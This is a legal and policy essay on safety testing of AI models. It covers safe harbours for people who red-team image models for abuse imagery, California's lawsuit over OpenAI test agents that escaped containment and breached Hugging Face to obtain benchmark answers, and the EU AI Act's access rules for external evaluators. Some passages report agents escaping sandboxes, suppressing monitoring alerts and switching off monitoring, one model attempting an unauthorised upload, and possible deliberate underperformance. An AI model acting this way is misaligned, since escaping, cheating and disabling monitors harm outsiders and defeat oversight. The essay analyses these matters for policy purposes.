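The figures show a serious problem, but they don't measure how much of it testing would prevent. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that many of the images come from open models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. An offender who has downloaded a model can adapt it on his own computer, whatever its developer found before release. AISI accepts that testing base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse. Testing should help most with models that companies host themselves, because a developer that finds a weakness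 can fix it for every user at once.

### The United States

American testers have no federal exemption, although the offence is less clear-cut than in Britain. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. Congress responded with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers such images if they are obscene. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal scholar who has become the main advocate of protection for testers, concluded in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse images but not others, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

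A tester can't rely on the constitutional distinction, because she doesn't know in advance what the model will produce, and a test that finds a failure produces an image. In *United States v. Anderegg*, which did not involve safety testing, prosecutors used section 1466A against a man who had allegedly made obscene images of fictional children with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The court let the production charge go ahead, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*.

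An outside researcher who gets past a hosted model's safeguards also risks being reported to the authorities by the company that runs it. Online platforms must report child abuse material that they find on their services. In the full paper, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn predicted that they would report AI-generated images without trying to work out which were legal.

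There is some direct evidence that the law has discouraged testing. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child protection nonprofit Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about the legal risk. When Thorn's own models perform badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners with permission to store and review the material. The Copyright Office looked for this sort of testimony in 2024 and did not find it. Thorn is a single organisation that would benefit from a change in the law, but Rust-Smith's account does link legal uncertainty to testing that Thorn wanted to do and didn't.

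Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute that lets companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter like its 2022 policy on security research, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. She thinks private agreements between the department and individual companies would not work on a large scale. States cannot protect testers from federal prosecution, but some, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a "good-faith CSAM [child sexual abuse material] prevention safe harbor".

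No bill in Congress appears to protect model testing. The closest is a proposal by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim. It would legally protect companies that follow guidelines on screening their training data for abuse images, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. The proposal went to committee in July 2025 and was still there in May 2026. Screening is useful, but preliminary research that Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University described to Mithani suggests that removing most images of a subject from the training data may not stop a model from depicting it.

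Congress has been more willing to protect companies that work for the police. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to shield approved cloud companies from liability when they store abuse material for law enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The bill gives a defence to named businesses under contract that meet security requirements, and the same approach would suit testers. Pfefferkorn says a safe harbour for testing meets resistance partly because it looks like a favour to large technology companies that many legislators want to punish.

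### The European Union

From December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act will ban AI systems for generating child abuse images. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development on a system before its release, which should leave developers some room to test their own models. It is less clear how the Act treats outsiders who test a product already on the market.

The AI Act's exclusions do not provide a defence under a member state's criminal law. In Germany, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) finds no criminal safe harbour for companies whose users create such images. Hosting the model abroad and offering it only in other countries does not guarantee immunity. Even terms of service that forbid the images can be used as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk. The paper recommends red teaming as one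 way to reduce liability, but a developer would first need a German lawyer's opinion on whether the test was legal.

### Objections to the exemption

People who want abuse images might pose as safety workers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. The British scheme goes further by requiring a minister to approve each tester. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson also promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). These controls should stop impostors more reliably than a safe harbour that a court applies afterwards. They are less useful against a legitimate tester who handles the images carelessly. To address that risk, the government is relying on expert advice about leaks and on possible fines.

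Looking at the images can also harm testers. The government has said that its expert group will consider researchers' wellbeing, and AISI expects the conditions to protect it, but the Act doesn't mention welfare. Contractors may have even less protection. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post, complains that AI companies often outsource red teaming to workers in developing countries. A British defence would not protect those workers from prosecution under their own countries' laws.

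Child safety campaigners mainly complained that testing would remain optional. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) quotes a call for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". Baroness Kidron and other members of the House of Lords proposed a similar duty in an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. It would have required online services to assess the risk of people using them to create abuse images, and regulated services to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days. The offence as enacted contains no such duty. When an MP asked about compulsory testing in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied only that "no option is off the table", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

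The government's better answer is that it can put pressure on developers in other ways. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that standalone chatbots mostly fell outside the Online Safety Act 2023. A minister has since told MPs that the 2026 Act lets the government bring them within its rules, according to Westminster Brief. A legal duty to keep illegal images off its chatbot would give a company a strong reason to test it. The duty might even persuade companies with little interest in safety, which a defence alone won't do.

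Making testing optional also limits what charities can do. The defence would protect the IWF from prosecution for the listed offences, which do not include hacking, but it would not require developers to give the charity access or stop them from closing its account. An authorised charity could test open models freely, but it would still need the company's cooperation to test most commercial ones.

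### Could authorised testers work on other forbidden subjects?

A government might want a similar exemption for testing whether AI systems give out instructions for weapons. The wording of the power to amend the list of offences looks broad enough to allow this, but the government told Parliament that it needed the power to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. Terrorism offences would be hard to fit within that purpose, so a new statute would be legally safer.

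Weapons testers also have less need of an exemption. An abuse image is illegal in itself, whereas much of the information that could help someone build a weapon is in textbooks and scientific papers that anyone may own. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but it allows a defence of reasonable excuse and gives academic research as an example. A university tester can rely on that defence without asking a minister, while a company's employee would have to argue that it covered her work too.

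The British approach is better suited to nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts much information about their design to people with official clearance, so an ordinary researcher may be unable to check whether a model's answer is accurate. For most biological and chemical risks, though, a licensing scheme could do harm by making currently legal tests look suspect if they were done without a licence. The Copyright Office feared that its own exemption might have a similar effect.

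Official authorisation would still have one advantage over the private vetting that OpenAI and Google use for their cybersecurity models. A researcher could ask a court to review a minister's refusal, which she generally can't do when a company rejects her.

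## California's lawsuit over OpenAI tests that reached outside systems

The laws discussed so far mostly concern testers and the companies whose models they test. In 2026, AI agents being tested got into computers belonging to outsiders who had not agreed to the tests. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its share of these incidents. The case may help settle what a developer owes outsiders when it experiments on a model with dangerous abilities.

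### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no connection to the internet. About 700 agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

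OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Further cases came to light. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

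Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports unauthorised access during a cybersecurity evaluation at Google. An outside company, Irregular, had tested Meta and Google models. The UK AI Security Institute has also run tests on the live internet, where a model that strays from its task can reach other people's computers.

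### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. It also names 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

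The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively. It says the company deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments and then failed to supervise them properly. It also alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Meanwhile, the company was assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

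No court has ruled on these allegations, but according to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The state also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's office has called them "cyber incidents", which suggests 80 events like the one at Hugging Face. Unless OpenAI explains what it counts as losing control, outsiders can't tell how many were break-ins and how many were agents opening a web page they weren't supposed to open.

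OpenAI has not given the state those details, according to the complaint. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. Bonta also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. KPBS reports that the state also wants damages, but the title of the complaint lists only penalties and equitable relief (remedies such as court orders and the return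 of money).

The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were that large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

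OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists what the company has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and creating a framework to identify agents that depart from its instructions. As of late November, no one appears to have reported a formal reply in court. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* summarises the latest news, Bonta's own newsletter of November 22.

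### What the state has to prove

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in criminal law and covers any statement likely to deceive the public. The state need not prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It would compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what the company did. OpenAI might answer that its statements accurately described its general practice and that the failures were exceptions, but this would be harder to argue if there were more than 80 failures.

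California courts have used several standards for unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Cybersecurity tests are clearly useful, because a developer can't protect anyone from its model without knowing what the model can do. The state therefore has to challenge how OpenAI ran its tests rather than testing in general. OpenAI might reply that its methods were normal for the industry. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. That would help OpenAI somewhat, but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

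A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. An attack on one company doesn't obviously fit this definition, so the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. The state also needs to show that the danger continues, because a court can't order a company to remove a nuisance that has already ended. The incidents discovered after July support that claim, though OpenAI's new safeguards weaken it.

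What OpenAI knew is likely to matter as well. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was harmful. This may explain why the state alleges so often that OpenAI knew about the risks. Some of the state's best evidence will be the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, according to the complaint.

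### The federal inquiry

An official confirmed on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though the attack may have given investigators more to look at.

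California's law resembles the ban on unfair or deceptive practices that the FTC enforces. Under that ban, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A customer whose dataset was on Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack from another company's experiment, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial.

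The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, so its main remedy would be an order governing the company's future conduct. Unlike Bonta's lawsuit, the inquiry covers several developers, which partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. Many investigations end without an accusation.

### Why hacking law fits badly

California's computer crime statute might seem a more obvious law to use, since the agents broke into someone's servers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed on September 29, alleging that OpenAI violated this statute. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses another person's computer system or causes someone else to do so. OpenAI says the case is "completely without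 merit".

The word "knowingly" makes hacking law difficult to apply here. Lawmakers wrote hacking statutes with human intruders in mind, who know when they are breaking into a server, but OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises the same problem because it generally requires intentional access. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack for days is therefore a possible defence under hacking law, even though it is one of the main accusations under the Unfair Competition Law.

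LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but removing that defence doesn't obviously prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in, which is an element of the offence.

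LASST could argue that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. The lawsuit alleges that the company switched off the filters that block harmful hacking and then didn't supervise the agents closely. A court might accept the argument if it also turned out that staff knew agents were already escaping and carried on anyway. LASST could also argue that the agents' own "knowledge" should be attributed to the company, as courts sometimes do with employees' knowledge. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and it is unclear whether a judge would accept the comparison.

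LASST must also show that it had a right to sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers rather than its own, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spends resources responding to a threat to its mission, as long as it doesn't spend them just to prepare a lawsuit. An attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss.

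### When an outside evaluator runs the test

OpenAI ran the July tests itself, which made it the obvious company to sue. Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside evaluator such as Irregular tests a developer's model, but that issue has not yet come up in these cases because neither LASST nor California has named an evaluator as a defendant.

Section 1714.46 applies to both the developer, which "developed" the AI, and the evaluator, which "used" it, so neither could defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Each could still blame the other. In an ordinary negligence case, a court would ask who had failed to take reasonable care, and much would depend on who controlled the part that failed. An evaluator that built a test environment and left it connected to the internet would probably be responsible. The developer might share the blame if it had supplied a model without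 safeguards and had not told the evaluator that the model had escaped from similar environments before.

The developer and the evaluator could both be liable to the same victim. In California, defendants who together cause a financial loss can each have to pay all of it and then argue between themselves about who owes what. A victim would therefore have good reason to sue the developer as well as a small evaluator, because the developer has more money, but would still need to prove that the developer was at fault.

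A negligence claim could also fail if the loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover such losses. For the same reason, a company that had spent large sums investigating a break-in might not recover the money if its equipment still worked.

The three-person nonprofit described at the beginning, whose model got into a stranger's server, would probably be the first to be held responsible for the intrusion, because its researchers chose the test, built the environment and gave the model its tools. If they were using an ordinary account, the model's developer could also say that its terms prohibited the test. The researchers would be in a better position if the developer had asked for the test and approved the environment in advance.

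They could ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover their costs if someone sued them, which would be valuable to a group with little money. An indemnity from them to the developer would be worth little, because three researchers could not pay for a serious accident, and the developer's lawyers might prefer to keep the test on the developer's own computers. Either way, the stranger is not a party to the contract and can still sue both of them. California law also voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows it is unlawful when doing it, so the contract could cover an accident but not a deliberate break-in.

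Some evaluators have no contract with the developer, such as those who download a model and test it on their own machines. The evaluator and the developer may also be competitors in different countries. The AI company Cohere said in October that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An evaluator without a contract would have nobody to share the cost with if such a test went wrong.

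Insurance might help with ordinary accidents but might not cover a catastrophe. On November 12, four nonprofits filed another lawsuit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the registration document for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these documents, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is far below that scale. Still, an insurer might hesitate to cover an evaluator when it can't easily estimate the worst outcome.

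### Safer tests or fewer reports

The case for liability is that developers currently save time and money by testing carelessly while others bear the costs. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack it had done nothing to cause. If OpenAI had to pay such costs, it would have a stronger reason to check its test environments before using them.

There is little evidence yet that the lawsuits have had this effect. OpenAI promised its new safeguards in August, about a month before LASST sued. It may have expected legal trouble, but it also had an embarrassing accident to explain to customers and politicians. The week LASST sued, OpenAI paused the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security concerns, but nothing suggests that the lawsuit was the reason. A court order requiring monitoring would be a clearer case of law changing how a developer tests.

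The opposite concern is that developers will respond by testing less, or by letting fewer outsiders test. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had temporarily halted external cybersecurity evaluations. The halt, which Anthropic later lifted, began before either California or LASST had sued OpenAI, so it is better evidence of how a company reacts to accidents than of how it reacts to lawsuits. Anthropic also lost the outside evaluators' work while the halt lasted.

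Disclosure is a more serious problem, because the state has used OpenAI's own publications against it. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. In November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cited both in the complaint, according to Broadband Breakfast. Other safety researchers would want to know about such findings, but a cautious lawyer might now advise a company to keep them private.

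The four nonprofits use developers' words in a similar way. Their complaint quotes warnings from the heads of several AI companies and cites a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of highly capable AI. They would have had less to quote from a company that had never discussed these risks.

By early November, though, the threat of legal action had not stopped OpenAI from publishing. Both of the reports that Bonta cited came out after his subpoena and LASST's lawsuit. It is unknown whether the company will publish as freely now that the state has sued. Secrecy would not necessarily have protected it, since the state's accusation of more than 80 incidents rests on what OpenAI told investigators. The gap between that number and the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public is part of the state's case.

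Lawsuits are probably most likely to discourage candour when reporting is voluntary, because a developer that publishes its failures gives prosecutors evidence that its quieter competitors don't. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, which has disclosed breaches of its own. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents, as the EU does for the most powerful models, would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

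The wording of any court order will also matter to outside evaluators. California objects that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, but evaluators sometimes rely on "helpful-only" models, which lack such safeguards. They could keep working under an order that required better containment and supervision. But if a judge required OpenAI to leave the safeguards on during every test, evaluators could not find out what the model would do for someone who had removed them.

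## What the EU AI Act gives and asks of independent evaluators

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI developers directly, including foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. It came into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. The Act places extra safety duties on companies that make systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these companies.

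The Act places few duties on independent evaluators, because it mainly regulates people who supply AI or use it in their business. It also gives evaluators few rights. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, offers evaluators much more.

### Research outside the Act

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes AI systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A university could train a small model to deceive people and study how the deception arises without owing any duties under the Act for making it. The university would lose this exclusion if it also sold the model as a product.

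Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on products that are not yet on the market or in service. According to Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, the legislators wanted to respect freedom of science, but they extended the exemption to commercial work too. A company can therefore build and attack a prototype chatbot without first meeting the requirements for a finished one.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends at release and does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A hospital testing an experimental triage tool could rely on the exclusion if it used fictional patients, but not if it used real ones. It is less clear how the definition applies to a hacking test on the live internet, because the evaluator is testing what the model could do if misused,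 not whether it serves its intended purpose.

Developers often use a model internally for months before they sell it. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, so internal use may bring a model within the rules before any customer sees it. No court appears to have settled when that happens.

Neither exclusion covers an outsider who tests a chatbot already on sale, because she did not develop it and its developer has released it. But she rarely needs an exclusion, because at most she would count as a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system professionally, and most deployers' duties concern either high-risk uses, such as hiring, or the labelling of deepfakes. She still has to obey data protection and criminal law.

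### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Evaluators who change a model face more legal risk, because they might become its "provider" under the Act and take on a developer's duties. Suppose a safety group downloads an open model that took 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The group fine-tunes it with another 10²¹ operations to see how easily harmful training data removes its safeguards.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The group used 10²¹, roughly 3,300 times less.

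Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used. If the group can't find out or estimate the figure, it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the limit for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The group's own computing would be about 3% of even the lower limit.

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for whether a change has significantly altered a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor proxy for systemic risk, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation and make it much more dangerous. The rule therefore spares both a careful group that keeps its altered model on its own computers and someone who removes the safeguards and posts the result online. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code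 of practice* calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion", so the Commission has some room to treat unusual cases differently.

### What developers must do

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these duties also apply to openly released models.

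Article 55 doesn't specify who has to do the testing. The Act's explanatory text mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate", so a company could plausibly comply using its own staff. The firm expectation that outsiders will take part comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission. Companies can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

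A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a systemic-risk model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 3.5 requires the company to have both its own teams and qualified independent external evaluators test the model.

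Under the code, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. The code does not define financial dependence. A firm with dozens of clients could probably charge a developer a fee and still qualify, but a nonprofit that got most of its income from a single developer would have trouble qualifying. Accenture might have to explain how its deal to promote Anthropic's tools affects its independence as an evaluator of Anthropic.

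Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. In place of a doctorate, the code accepts equivalent research experience, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used evaluation. A three-person nonprofit could meet that standard, though it might find the security requirements expensive.

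### When a developer can do without outsiders

A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, except for negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect the model to cause harm in new ways. This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, but a new flagship would usually be too capable to qualify.

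The weakness is that any model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference model, provided the developer knows enough about it and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore exempt a new model by comparing it with an old one that no independent evaluator tested.

The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. If it fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, and justify the absence of evaluators in its model report to the AI Office. In theory, a company could set terms that no evaluator would accept and then claim that it had found nobody, and it would be up to the AI Office to notice.

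A genuine shortage of evaluators is also possible. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs said they had assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce is a few hundred people worldwide, which would be too few for that many models.

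### Time and access before release

External evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers: access to the model, information, time, computing power and engineering help. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal signals, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission, which stops it from learning their tests and training the model to pass them.

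The code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. SecureBio received four for OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, although OpenAI had signed the code. A fifth of the suggested time is hard to call a minor departure, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example of what would usually be suitable. OpenAI might also argue that SecureBio was reusing familiar tests or that other evaluators filled the gap.

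Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make this definition more specific in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and research, and sorted the kinds of access into three levels matched to the code's three standards.

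| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Send prompts before release, including to versions without safety training; read the chain of thought; switch filters off | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("state of the art") | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
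| AL3 ("more innovative") | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The extra access changes what an evaluator can find. With AL1 access, she can ask a model for help with a weapon and get poor answers, but she may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. With AL2, she can fine-tune the model on relevant examples, and if its answers quickly become good, it probably had the knowledge already. AL3 would let her look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance. Researchers have tried this on open models, but the paper found no examples of outside evaluators doing it on closed ones.

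Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the code allows and is suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. They also think companies could already offer AL2 without much danger. Deeper access could expose trade secrets or help a thief reconstruct parts of the model, but the developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. The study relies on public information, so companies may give more access than it records.

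Its most awkward finding is that Anthropic gave the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a week in 2025, well short of even the lowest level. The code defines best practice partly by what developers accept as best, so if all of them allowed a week, they could start to claim that a week was the accepted practice. The code's explicit reference to 20 days offers some protection against this and makes the levels easier for an evaluator to use in a negotiation.

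### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the code addresses the problem of researchers losing their accounts. After releasing a systemic-risk model, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this measure. Signatories must publish their criteria for judging applicants.

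They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' tests or publications. This combines the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. In return, an evaluator must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use her findings as a threat. She must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The company may ask for a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

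The promise seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who opens an ordinary account and starts testing can't assume it protects her. The university researcher who studied whether a chatbot gave poorer patients worse medical advice might have trouble getting accepted, because medical bias is not one of the four risks every signatory must assess. A company could include it as a risk to fundamental rights, but she would have to persuade the company to do so.

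An independent evaluator would have little recourse if a model provider broke a promise to her. Under the Act, only businesses that build on a provider's models have a formal right to complain about that provider to the AI Office. An evaluator can still write to the Office, which might look into the matter if the provider was relying on the code of practice to show that it complied with the law.

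### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 organisations as full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters to evaluators. Many of the other full signatories, such as the translation and writing businesses, probably have no model powerful enough for that chapter to apply.

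Meta refused to sign the code, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. All four must still obey the Act if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU, but they can choose another way to show compliance. The 20-day guideline, the free access and the promise not to retaliate appear only in the code, so a researcher who wants to test Meta's closed models cannot rely on them.

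It is unclear how much the code has changed what its signatories do. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators before it existed. The code may have made those arrangements harder to abandon, particularly for a company under pressure to release a model quickly, but nobody has published a comparison that would show this.

### What the Commission can do

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

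The Commission usually begins by requesting documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. These experts would not need the developer's invitation, and a company that refused access would risk a fine.

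The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

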